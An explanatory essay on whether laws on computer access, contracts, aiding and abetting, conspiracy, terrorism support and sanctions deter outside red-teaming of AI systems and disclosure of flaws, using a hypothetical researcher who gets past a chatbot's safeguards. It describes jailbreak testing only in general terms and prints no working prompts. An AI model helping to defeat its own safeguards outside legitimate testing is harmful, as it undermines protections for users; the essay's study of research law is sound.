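# Do laws against assistance and information sharing deter AI security research and incident disclosure?

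## The research, the laws and the claimed effect

Most legal systems punish people who help others commit a crime. Many also punish people who spread dangerous information or tools, or who get into computers without permission. Legislators aimed these laws at attackers and their helpers, but people who test AI systems for weaknesses also make systems misbehave, write down how they did it and tell others. Security researchers have complained for decades that the law distinguishes poorly between the two groups, and that honest testers give up useful work as a result. Defenders of the laws can answer that prosecutors rarely pursue honest testers, and that a little fear makes testers more careful.

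### Testing, disclosure and incidents

Red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or misbehave, to find and fix its weaknesses. The term comes from computer security, where a red team has permission to imitate an attacker. The US standards agency NIST partly keeps this meaning. Its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes structured testing, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. Much of the testing in dispute is instead the kind described in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that AI companies protect outside testers. It uses the term for tests of publicly released systems by people outside the company, with or without the company's consent. Employees have authorisation, meaning the owner's permission to access or test the system, but outsiders usually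 have only an account and a contract, which causes much of the legal trouble.

Vulnerability research, the search for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in any kind of software or device, is older than AI security research. Its practitioners have developed a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker of the system first and the public later, on an agreed timetable. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, a remedy, public announcement, and deployment of the fix by whoever runs the affected system. Security professionals disagree about when to publish, in how much detail and to whom. Many people still speak of "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC avoids the term in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* because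 vendors use it to criticise finders who publish before a patch exists, and finders use it to criticise vendors who take too long to write one.

An AI system can have a problem that involves no attacker, such as a chatbot giving an ordinary user dangerous medical advice. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a common form for reporting such problems, therefore uses "flaw" as the widest term. A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not harm has occurred. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. An incident is a real event in which a system caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Incident reporting means telling a company, a public database or a regulator about such an event, and the EU's AI Act contains a duty to do so for high-risk systems. The line between flaw and incident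 is blurry, because a successful red-teaming test arguably causes a real breach of policy, which is enough to make it an incident. Anyone who drafts a duty to report has to decide whether tests count.

### One finding, from first test to publication

Suppose a researcher with no ties to an AI company pays for an ordinary account with its public chatbot. She finds a way around the model's safeguards and gets it to answer requests it normally refuses. Such findings are common. In December 2025 the British government announced that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, although the safeguards were improving (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the following February, also found that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

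The researcher has used a computer that belongs to somebody else. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute, creates criminal and civil liability for obtaining information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The United Kingdom has the Computer Misuse Act. Her account gives her authorised access, and *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024), a handbook for non-lawyers, explains that since the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, using such access for a forbidden purpose generally doesn't violate the CFAA. She is more exposed under contract law, because she accepted terms of service when she signed up. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited this sort of bypass.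 If she opened the account under a false name, she may also be accused of fraud.

She then repeats the test to confirm the finding and saves the outputs, because a company can do little with a report that it cannot reproduce. Most of what a chatbot writes is lawful to keep. But some material is unlawful to possess whatever the reason, above all sexual images of children, real or synthetic, and the *FLARE-AI* paper warns that even holding or submitting it as evidence may be a crime. A person testing an image generator's safeguards could end up with such a file unintentionally. Access law may also become relevant again, because if the company blocks her and she finds another way in, it is unclear whether the block withdrew her authorisation.

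Next she talks it over with colleagues, which means sharing a method that a criminal could use. Laws on sharing make some transfers of information or tools offences in themselves. Assistance liability, which means responsibility for helping, encouraging or conspiring with a wrongdoer, would come into question if one of the colleagues, or someone further down the chain, used the method to commit a crime and a prosecutor alleged that she had helped. Her liability would then depend largely on the mental element, meaning what she must have intended, known or suspected, which differs widely between offences. If a colleague lives abroad, export rules may apply too. The American rules restrict the transfer of certain unpublished information about encryption and security, but they exempt fundamental research and treat a manuscript sent to fellow researchers as published if its author means to publish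 it, so she is probably safe under them.

So she writes to the company, and her message is also a signed account of how she broke its terms. Many companies invite such reports, and some pay for them through bug bounties. Park and Albert caution that an invitation does not stop a company from taking legal action unless it includes a safe harbour, here meaning a promise not to sue over conduct that meets stated conditions. If she has signed a non-disclosure agreement, perhaps in return for deeper access to the model, it may limit what she can report or publish.

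The company now has legal worries of its own, because reporting laws mostly bind developers. Disclose.io (2026) concluded in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* that American state bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, regulate developers and not researchers. A Michigan bill, for instance, lists "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" among the critical risks that large developers must plan for. Whether the company must report our researcher's bypass to a regulator would depend on how the particular law defines an incident.

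A finding can also set off a government response that testers would not have predicted. In June 2026, according to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, a report of a safeguard bypass prompted the US government to impose export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all users. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who said she was the only outside expert to have read the report, maintained that it described ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. More than a hundred security experts called on Washington to lift the controls.

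When she finally publishes, laws on sharing matter more because anyone can read her work, including attackers. In the United States, the First Amendment protects publishing code in many circumstances, including to illustrate a vulnerability, but the protection weakens as the code becomes more closely tied to a specific crime. Park and Albert consider the risk highest for tools intended for criminal use, and they advise researchers to keep records of what they meant a tool to do. If she releases software that automates the bypass, American copyright law may also apply, because it forbids trafficking in tools made primarily to get around certain access controls. If she writes that the company ignored the problem for years, she should be able to prove it, because a statement of fact that damages a reputation can be defamation only if it is false.

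### Prosecutors, plaintiffs and regulators

These laws differ in who enforces them and what the penalties are. The government prosecutes criminal cases, and a conviction can bring a fine, prison and a criminal record. Civil cases are lawsuits, usually brought by a private party, and the worst outcome is an order to pay money or to stop doing something. Civil liability covers far more conduct than criminal liability, since breaking a contract is rarely a crime. Regulatory liability comes from breaking rules that an authority supervises, such as a duty to notify it of an incident or to get a licence before exporting. The usual penalty is a fine, but serious breaches of export rules can be crimes.

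Because several parties can take legal action against researchers, restraint by one of them offers limited protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department advised its lawyers not to bring CFAA charges against people who had only done good-faith research, meaning testing to find and correct weaknesses in a way designed to avoid harm. That policy does not bind courts, and a company can still bring its own civil suit under the CFAA if it can plausibly claim at least $5,000 of harm. Some courts have let companies count the cost of investigating the intrusion towards that sum.

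Companies seldom sue, because a lawsuit is expensive, the damages for a small breach of terms are small, and the publicity is bad. Threatening to sue, however, costs almost nothing. A cease-and-desist letter, which demands that the recipient stop and hints at court action, has no special legal force. The recipient need not answer it, and such letters sometimes misstate the law. But a researcher who receives one has to find a lawyer to check whether it does, and her university's own lawyers may prefer to avoid the risk even where her work is probably lawful. A letter can also weaken her legal position, since some American courts have treated one, combined with terms of service, as a sign that the recipient no longer had authorisation. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) summarises a recent study in which the researchers and lawyers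 interviewed described threats as costly even when the claim was doubtful and the company never went to court. In Park and Albert's experience, organisations with mature security teams threaten less, because they know that threats reduce the number of flaws people report to them.

### What counts as a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful or socially useful conduct because they fear legal consequences. American judges have used the word "chill" in free-speech cases since 1952, but with a narrower meaning. *Chill* (Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky, 2026) quotes several scholars' definitions, most of which concern a law or government action that deters protected speech. It also notes that US courts have very rarely struck down an otherwise valid law for chilling anything other than protected speech. Our researcher's paper is speech, but her tests may not be, and if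 fear stops her from running them, there will be no paper for a court to protect.

A law that deters a would-be fraudster from using a bypass has worked, so deterrence alone is no objection to it. The objection is that the same law also stops researchers, which can happen in two ways. A researcher might drop a lawful test because she cannot tell whether it is legal, in which case clearer wording or an hour with a good lawyer would help. Or she might drop a test that the law does forbid but that would have done good, in which case she disagrees with what the legislature chose to prohibit. Some tests should be deterred even when the researcher is honest, such as running a real attack against a live service that holds other people's data. Researchers also have reasons other than liability to avoid such a test.

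A researcher who fears legal trouble doesn't always stop. She may test something tamer, wait longer before publishing, or tell only her friends. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues listed these kinds of responses among AI testers, but they relied on informal discussions with colleagues and did not measure them. Such changes are harder to judge than abandoned research. For example, coordinated disclosure also involves waiting to publish until the company has a fix.

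### Coverage, pursuit and behaviour

People who argue about chilling effects often merge three questions: whether the law's wording covers the work, whether anyone prosecutes, sues or threatens researchers under it, and whether researchers change what they do. Statutes and court decisions help show what the law covers. Legal action and threats are harder to count, because a threatening letter that makes a researcher quietly back down leaves no public record. To learn whether researchers change their behaviour, someone has to ask them or watch what they do, as Park and Thomas (2026) did in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, which draws on the accounts of 36 researchers and eight professionals who support them.

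Whether a law covers security research does not settle whether researchers are deterred. American export rules require anyone who publishes encryption source code to notify the Department of Commerce and the National Security Agency. According to Park and Albert, researchers routinely break some of these rules, and in more than two dozen years the government has never enforced them against a researcher. Most people carry on with the work even though the law covers it. In contrast, a baseless threat from a company's lawyer can make a researcher give up a test that no law forbids. The ten state AI bills place no duties on researchers, yet Disclose.io still expects a chilling effect and complains that none of them contains a safe harbour for security research done with AI.

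Researchers may also not notice that a law covers their work. According to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), many academics do not consider legal risk at all, or assume that the ethics board has dealt with it. A law will not deter researchers who have never thought about it, although a company could still sue them under it. So even a long list of statutes that might apply is weak evidence that anybody has stopped testing.

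Evidence about behaviour is hard to interpret because it is difficult to know what a researcher would have done without the law. People drop projects because they run out of money, the company closes their account, or the idea was poor, and fear of a lawsuit may be one reason among several. Studies also tend to cover people who did the research and got into trouble, because those who read the terms of service and chose another subject are much harder to find.

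## Why the law punishes helpers and sharers, and how a penalty can deter the wrong people

The practical case for assistance liability is that suppliers are often easier to catch and deter than attackers. An attacker may use a false name, live in a country that will not extradite him, and own nothing a court could seize. The person who sold him the tool or rented him the server often has a registered business and a bank account in the prosecuting country. Police can find her, and because she earns only a fee from the crime, a modest threat of punishment may be enough to make her stop. She may also supply hundreds of other attackers. This argument is hard to rebut when a supplier knows what her customers do.

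Another reason to punish helpers is that some harms cannot be undone. A court can make a thief repay money, but it cannot make stolen medical records private again. For such harms, legislators have good reason to step in earlier, when the tool or knowledge changes hands, even if many of those transfers would have led to nothing. American law goes far in this direction. In 2010 the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a ban on helping listed terrorist groups, even though the Americans who challenged it wanted only to teach two such groups peaceful skills, such as using international law and applying for humanitarian aid. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky object that the Court gave no weight to the speech that the ban would discourage.

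Publishing a method of attack can help many more wrongdoers than teaching it to one person, because anyone can copy it and the author can't choose who reads it. Even an author with good intentions can't control what those readers do with it. Most cyberattacks exploit vulnerabilities that are already known, according to *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, an economic analysis of when to publish. A way past a chatbot's safeguards may be a paragraph of text that anyone can paste in, so using it takes less skill than using most software exploits.

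### Whether publication helps defenders

Defenders read the same publications as attackers. An administrator who learns of a weakness can switch off the faulty feature before a fix exists, and a rival developer can check its own model for the same problem. Publication also puts pressure on the company to fix the weakness. Coordinated disclosure depends on that pressure, because a deadline means little if the company knows the finder won't dare to publish when it passes. A law that makes publication legally risky therefore weakens the finder's position even if she never intended to publish before the deadline.

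Economists have tried to measure whether disclosure makes software vendors release patches faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe vulnerabilities faster, and patched more slowly when CERT/CC had not handled the case. The group later published the work in a journal as *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010).

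The result is less certain than those figures suggest. The blog Shape of Code (2016) replotted the group's data, which cover 2001 to 2003, as a curve showing how long vulnerabilities went unpatched. This simple comparison did not support the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster, but it can mislead. If finders tend to report the worst vulnerabilities privately, and vendors fix the worst ones first, privately reported vulnerabilities will seem to be patched faster whatever effect publicity has. The estimate of 29 days depends on how well the statistical model separated these influences.

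Even if the estimate is right, publishing a vulnerability to get a faster patch also exposes users until the patch arrives. Suppose a vendor would take 89 days to fix a privately reported vulnerability and 60 days to fix a public one. Publication gets users the fix 29 days sooner, but for 60 days anyone can read about an unpatched vulnerability. Coordinated disclosure is meant to keep most of the speed without that exposure. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. A company that hosts its own model can change the safeguards for every user at once, without waiting for customers to install anything, but many bypasses have no single fix, and a company cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

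### Who stops and who carries on

So the laws may prevent some harm and also block some repairs. Which effect is larger depends on whom they deter, and economists usually approach that question through Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker treated crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if the expected utility, meaning the average satisfaction after weighting each outcome by its probability, is higher than the person could get by spending the time on something else. In his notation the expected utility is

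*EU* = *p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*)

where *Y* is the gain from the offence, *p* the chance of conviction, *f* the punishment expressed in money and *U* the person's utility. For somebody indifferent to risk, who cares only about the average result, this reduces to *Y* − *pf*. A researcher faces several legal risks at once, and not all of them are convictions. Extending the formula to her case, she runs a test if

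*B* > *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + …

where *B* is her private benefit over the next best use of her time, and each *p* and *c* are the chance and the cost of one kind of legal trouble.

Invented figures can illustrate the choice facing the researcher who found a way past a chatbot's safeguards. The test is worth 5,000 to her in reputation and future work. She faces a 10% chance of a legal threat that would cost 30,000 in legal fees and lost time, and a 0.2% chance of a prosecution that would cost 2 million. An attacker would gain 100,000 from the same weakness and faces a 1% chance of the same prosecution.

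| Case | Private gain | Expected cost of threats | Expected cost of prosecution | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 5,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | Drops the test |
| Attacker | 100,000 | 0 | 20,000 | Goes ahead |
| Researcher, no risk of prosecution | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0 | Goes ahead |
| Researcher, no risk of prosecution, twice the chance of a threat | 5,000 | 6,000 | 0 | Drops the test |

If the public would have gained 200,000 from her test, the table does not include that sum, because she does not receive it. A penalty that is small compared with the value of the work can therefore stop it. A private company can also stop it, even after the government has promised not to prosecute. A payment can instead encourage the work. In the first row, a bug bounty of 2,500 would have been enough to change her mind.

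The attacker is five times as likely to be prosecuted as the researcher, even though researchers are much easier to catch. The chance of prosecution is the chance of being identified multiplied by the chance of being charged once identified. Police might identify one attacker in fifty, and prosecutors might charge half of those, which makes 1%. The researcher publishes under her own name, so anyone can identify her, and she is safe only as long as prosecutors and company lawyers choose to leave her alone. She can't hide as the attacker does, because credit for the work is most of what she gains from it.

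A legislature could deter this attacker by raising the penalty. At a 1% chance of prosecution, being prosecuted would have to cost him more than 10 million. If the researcher faced the same penalty, her expected cost of prosecution would rise from 4,000 to 20,000. Alternatively, the police could catch more attackers. He would stop once his chance of prosecution passed 5%, and her expected cost would stay at 4,000. But detectives cost money every year, while a longer maximum sentence costs almost nothing to enact. Becker thought the same temptation to save money explained the severe punishments and low conviction rates of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England and America.

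Attitudes to risk probably widen the gap. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to a percentage increase in the penalty than to an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction, while the reverse holds for people who enjoy risk. The American crime data he used suggested that offenders belonged mostly to the second group. A salaried researcher with a family may well belong to the first, in which case a tiny chance of ruin weighs on her more than the 4,000 in the table. Becker also pointed out that a prison term costs more to someone who could earn more outside.

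The penalty may still be justified. It deters an attacker who would gain only 15,000, because his expected cost is 20,000. If an attack of that size does a million in damage, preventing one makes up for losing five tests worth 200,000 each. The case for the law therefore depends on how many attackers it deters for each researcher it deters.

### Vague rules and fear of error

In the table the researcher either runs the test or drops it, but she can also run a milder version, and a vague rule gives her a reason to. Suppose both versions are lawful and she no longer risks prosecution. The bold test is still worth 5,000 with a 10% chance of a threat, which leaves her 2,000 ahead on average. The mild test is worth 4,000 with a 2% chance of a threat, which leaves her 3,400 ahead on average. She runs the mild test, and the flaw that only the bold test would have found remains undiscovered.

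Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, analysed how much risk a person will impose on others without knowing where a court will draw the line. The chance that the court will let him off lowers the expected penalty for carelessness, so he is tempted to take less care than the law requires. But each extra bit of care improves his chance of paying nothing, which tempts him to take more care than required. Calfee and Craswell found that the balance depends heavily on the penalty for a slight breach. If someone barely over the line has to pay for all the harm, overcompliance can be likely, even where courts err equally in both directions. If he pays only for the part of the harm that exceeded the limit, overcompliance disappears. Craswell and Calfee (1986) took up the subject in a journal article,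 *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*.

Legal trouble for researchers mostly resembles the first arrangement. A lawyer's bill or a criminal record does not shrink because the breach was narrow. This also casts doubt on the common recommendation to multiply the penalty by one over the chance of being caught, so that an offence detected one time in a hundred carries a hundredfold penalty. Calfee and Craswell showed that under a vague standard with full damages, the right multiplier is always smaller than this formula gives, and sometimes below one.

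*Probabilistic Compliance*, an article on legal uncertainty and deterrence, concludes that less uncertainty tends to produce more compliant behaviour, so a vague law may embolden people who are willing to gamble while it restrains the cautious. Institutions are often cautious. After a presidential order in 2020 restricted diversity training by federal contractors, the University of Iowa ended such programmes for all its employees. The order may have covered only those paid with federal money, but Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky cite the university's explanation that its general counsel suspected it might apply to everyone. A university lawyer who reviews a proposal to attack a commercial AI model has similar reasons to read the law broadly, since the university would bear much of the cost of a lawsuit and gain little from the paper.

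Clearer wording would not remove the whole problem. *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978), the classic account of chilling effects, traces them to the possibility of legal error. A speaker may be certain that she has done nothing unlawful and still expect some chance that a court will decide otherwise, or that winning will cost more than the speech was worth. Schauer distinguished this from the deterrence of unlawful conduct, which he considered benign. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it worried that critics of officials would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" if they might have to prove every fact in court.

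If courts cannot avoid errors, they can choose which kind to make, usually by requiring proof of a guilty state of mind. In 2023, the Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to show at least recklessness, accepting that some genuine threats would go unpunished. The equivalent rule for security tools would punish only people who intended or knew of a crime, so some suppliers who suspected the truth and preferred not to ask would escape punishment.

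### Doubts about the theory

Courts and scholars invoke chilling effects far more often than anyone has measured them. In *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect*, Kendrick accepts that the effect may be real and that the law should take account of it. But she objects that detecting a chill requires predicting what people would have said under a different rule, and choosing a remedy requires predicting how much speech each alternative would restore. These predictions are usually guesses, so judges can use them to justify almost any rule. Bedi complains that lawyers treat the effect as self-evident although little or no empirical work has examined whether it exists.

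The worked example illustrates Kendrick's point. If a reform cut the researcher's chance of prosecution from 0.2% to 0.1%, her expected legal costs would fall to exactly 5,000, and she would be indifferent about whether to run the test. With slightly different figures, the same reform would lead to many additional tests or none. Nobody knows the true chance of prosecution to within a factor of two, and her decision depends on what she believes it to be.

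Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, doubts that people make such calculations. He cites a large body of research finding that people seldom know the law, often don't weigh drawbacks against benefits, and respond weakly to the threat of punishment. If fear of punishment has little effect on people, it does little to deter researchers, which undermines the complaint about these laws, but it also does little to deter attackers, which undermines part of the case for punishing helpers. Seizing a tool or shutting down a server would still work, since neither depends on fear.

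Penney attributes chilling effects to social conformity instead of deterrence. When people are unsure what is allowed, they look for what others consider acceptable and act accordingly. On this account, a chill changes what people do as well as silencing them. His main evidence against the deterrence theory is his own study of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, which drew nearly 81 million views over 32 months spanning the June 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell suddenly by about a quarter that month, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable drop. Reading Wikipedia is legal, and the press had reported no arrests for it, so Penney concludes that fear of legal harm cannot explain the result.

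The drop in page views is striking, but the conclusion is too strong. Penney himself allows that a person under surveillance might fear a false accusation, which is the kind of fear of legal error that Schauer described. The page views cannot show which worry kept readers away.

The two accounts lead to different expectations about security research. If researchers calculate their risks, lower penalties and fewer threats should lead them to resume testing, but if they conform, much depends on what their colleagues and employers consider normal. Testing AI systems from outside is new and has few settled customs, so a newcomer may have little except the company's terms of service to show what is acceptable.

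## Liability for helping others and for belonging to a group

A researcher's legal risk depends on what the law treats as help. Assistance liability usually has three elements: someone commits a wrong, someone else does an act that helps or encourages it, and the helper has a guilty state of mind. The act of help is rarely in doubt, because a working method for getting past a model's safeguards is useful to attackers no matter who wrote it.

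Whether the assisted act is itself a crime matters more than researchers may expect. If members of a red-team chat group lend a colleague accounts and prompts to test a live service without its owner's permission, and the test is a crime under access law, they have helped to commit it. Good intentions are not much of a defence, because the members wanted the test to succeed. Members of an honest group may therefore face more legal risk from one another's tests than from a fraudster who reads their messages. If the test only breaks terms of service, there is usually no crime to assist. A paid tester is safer when her client owns the system, because the client can authorise the test.

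### Four states of mind

When a stranger commits the crime, most cases depend on the helper's state of mind. Suppose a stranger asks our researcher for the exact prompts that got past the chatbot's safeguards, and she sends them. She acts with purpose if she wants him to commit fraud with them, and with knowledge if she is practically certain that he will. She is reckless if she sees a real risk that he will and sends them anyway. She has mere foresight, which is weaker, if she knows only that some of the people who ask for such prompts are criminals. American law on aiding and abetting and the British *Serious Crime Act 2007* differ in how they treat her.

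| Her state of mind | American aiding and abetting | Serious Crime Act 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Liable if he commits the fraud | Liable even if he never tries |
| Knowledge | Disputed, but near-certainty about a particular crime can be evidence of intent | Liable unless she proves that she acted reasonably |
| Recklessness | Not liable | Generally not liable |
| Mere foresight | Not liable | Not liable |

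### American law and the indifferent supplier

Under American criminal law, a person is liable for helping with a crime only if they take an active step intending the crime to succeed. The Supreme Court applied much the same idea to civil lawsuits in *Twitter v. Taamneh* in May 2023. The family of a man killed in an ISIS attack on a Turkish nightclub had sued social media companies whose platforms the group had used to recruit and raise money. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". It ruled unanimously for the companies, which knew that ISIS was among their users but had given it no special treatment.

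The Court was again unanimous in June 2025, when it rejected Mexico's suit against seven American gun manufacturers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes the opinion at length. The Court accepted that some dealers sell to Mexican traffickers and that the manufacturers know it. But it reasoned that failing to stop other people's crimes rarely counts as helping them, and that a merchant who knows some customers will misuse his goods is not responsible for their crimes unless he promotes those crimes and makes them his own.

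The Court contrasted both cases with that of Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction it had upheld in 1943. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year, but Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The company gave him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

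The third recent case is about copyright. Record companies sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices of piracy on its customers' connections over about two years, and by their count Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for piracy. A jury awarded the companies a billion dollars. On 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that Cox was not liable. Seven of them held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it, so knowing about the infringement is not enough.

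Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority's rule too narrow and would have kept the ordinary rules of aiding and abetting. She reached the same result because Cox knew which connections pirates had used but not who the pirates were. In her view, a court may infer intent when someone acts while practically certain of the consequences. Her example is a person who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot someone.

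A public repository of AI findings is much like Cox's service, since anyone can read it on the same terms and it has obvious lawful uses. The same is true of a chat group that discusses methods in general. When an unknown requester gives no reason, the researcher can at most foresee misuse. Her position is much closer to Sotomayor's gun example if he tells her which pensioners he plans to rob. Under Direct Sales, a jury could conclude that a paid tester has a stake in a client's crimes if she knows about them and keeps adapting her methods for the client.

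Writing instructions also carries a small legal risk for researchers. Sotomayor quotes an earlier ruling, *Grokster*, which listed teaching people how to infringe among the ways of actively encouraging infringement, and a write-up of a bypass is a set of instructions. A report written so that a company can reproduce the problem does not encourage fraud, but a tutorial that recommends the same prompts for writing phishing emails might.

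Conspiracy is the crime of agreeing to commit a crime, even if the planned crime is never completed. Federal prosecutors must prove an agreement and an intention to carry it out, and the general statute also requires a step by at least one member. Being in a chat group or reading a plan posted there is not an agreement. But someone who joins a plan can be responsible for further crimes that other members commit in pursuit of it, if those crimes were foreseeable. This rule applies only to people who have joined. A repository maintainer or a tester who sells to a conspirator has not joined unless she works to make the scheme succeed, as the company Direct Sales did when it was convicted of conspiracy.

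Civil plaintiffs also lost in June 2026, when the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit by members of the Falun Gong movement, who alleged that Cisco had knowingly built technology that the Chinese government used to persecute them. Fox Business' *Supreme Court dismisses Falun Gong lawsuit accusing Cisco of helping China* reports a six-to-three vote. According to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, the Court held that neither of the two human-rights statutes involved lets private parties sue over aiding and abetting.

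This trend protects both testers and the companies they test. *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that corporations have no incentive to reduce harm to others when the harmful activity is profitable, and that liability can create one. An AI company that is not liable for its users' crimes therefore has one less reason to welcome outside researchers who show how its product could be used to commit them.

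### The British offences

The Serious Crime Act 2007 creates three offences of encouraging or assisting crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Section 44 covers a person who intends to encourage or assist a crime, though foreseeing that result does not by itself prove intent. Section 45 covers a person who believes that somebody will commit a crime and that her act will help. Section 46 covers a person who believes that one or more of several crimes will be committed and that her act will help, but does not know which. In each case the act need only be capable of helping, and nobody has to commit the crime. The maximum penalty is generally that of the crime she might have helped.

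Under the Act, recklessness is enough only for the details of a crime, such as whether the other person would act with the required guilty mind, and not for whether the crime will happen. The need to prove belief may protect researchers less than it appears to, because under section 49 a person can hold the necessary belief by thinking the crime will happen if certain conditions are met. A researcher who writes to a company that criminals will use her method unless it fixes the flaw has put a conditional belief on record, and although the letter helps no criminal, publishing the method later might.

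Publishing to a large audience makes the problem worse. A researcher who sends her prompts to one stranger seldom knows what he will do, but if she posts them in a repository with 10,000 readers, she may be quite sure that at least one of them will commit fraud. American courts treat this as general knowledge about bad actors and disregard it. Under a literal reading of section 45, posting the prompts with that belief could be a crime. A British court might well require a more definite belief about a particular offence, but the section does not clearly require one.

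She could then rely on section 50, under which she is not guilty if she proves that she acted reasonably. The court considers how serious the expected crime was, her purpose and any authority she claims, and it can consider other factors too, according to the government's explanatory notes. If she warned the company, waited for a fix and left out the working prompts, she has a good case. A paid tester whose client forged the authorization for the test can also rely on section 50 if he reasonably believed the client. So can a researcher who asked an unknown requester for his reasons and got a convincing lie.

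But the defendant has to prove all this, after prosecutors have charged her. The same Act puts a lighter burden on members of the intelligence services in some cases with a foreign element. They need only point to enough evidence that their act was necessary for their work, and prosecutors must then disprove this beyond reasonable doubt.

Another rule partly protects members of a chat group. Under sections 45 and 46, helping someone does not count if that person's only crime would be to encourage or assist others, so a member isn't liable merely because a colleague might unlawfully pass her method on. Living abroad protects her less, because where she was when she helped does not matter if she knows or believes that the crime might take place in England or Wales.

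### Listed groups and listed people

The American ban on material support for terrorist groups covers almost any property or service, including training and expert advice, given to an organisation that the Secretary of State has listed. The helper must know that the group is on the list or that it engages in terrorism. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that the helper need not intend to further the group's violence. The maximum prison term is 20 years, or life if someone dies as a result.

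The statutory definitions, quoted in a case brief of the ruling, closely fit security work. Training means teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge, and expert advice means advice that draws on "scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". Workshops on bypassing safeguards and on defending a website both count as training. Their purpose makes no difference, because Congress found that these groups are so tainted by their crimes that any contribution helps them commit more crimes.

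The Court distinguished independent activity from activity coordinated with a listed organisation. A person may praise a listed organisation, argue for its cause or even be a member, but she may not work for it, advise it or speak under its direction. A public repository is independent speech under this test, even if a terrorist reads it. A member of a chat group who doesn't know that another member belongs to a listed organisation commits no offence by teaching him, but she does if she finds out and keeps coaching him. The same rule applies when someone she doesn't know asks for help. A paid tester who knowingly secures a listed organisation's own servers breaks the law, even though she carries out no attack.

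The case also documents a chilling effect of sorts. The plaintiffs, two American citizens and six organisations, sued in 1998 because they were afraid to begin their peaceful teaching. Twelve years later the Supreme Court agreed that they faced a credible threat of prosecution, but ruled against them. People who challenge a law before anyone has been prosecuted have to describe such a fear, so the plaintiffs had an interest in claiming it, but they did spend more than a decade in litigation over it. Margulies (2011), in *Advising Terrorism*, answers critics who saw a new McCarthyism in the ruling. He describes the Court as concerned with limiting the human capital of groups such as Hamas. This is persuasive for the listed groups themselves, since skill is at least as hard to replace as money. The ban has also spread beyond groups with political aims, as the US government listed several drug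 cartels as terrorist organisations in 2025.

Sanctions law depends even less on what the helper knows. Without a licence, Americans may not provide services to people and institutions blacklisted by the Treasury, which can include universities and hacking groups. A criminal conviction requires a wilful breach, but civil liability is strict, so the Treasury can penalise somebody who did not know that the recipient was on a list. An exemption for information protects the exchange of finished publications but not work made to order. A public repository is therefore mostly safe, but privately coaching a blacklisted member of a chat group or running a paid test for a blacklisted laboratory may not be. Requests from unknown people are harder to judge because a helper cannot check a pseudonym against a list of names.

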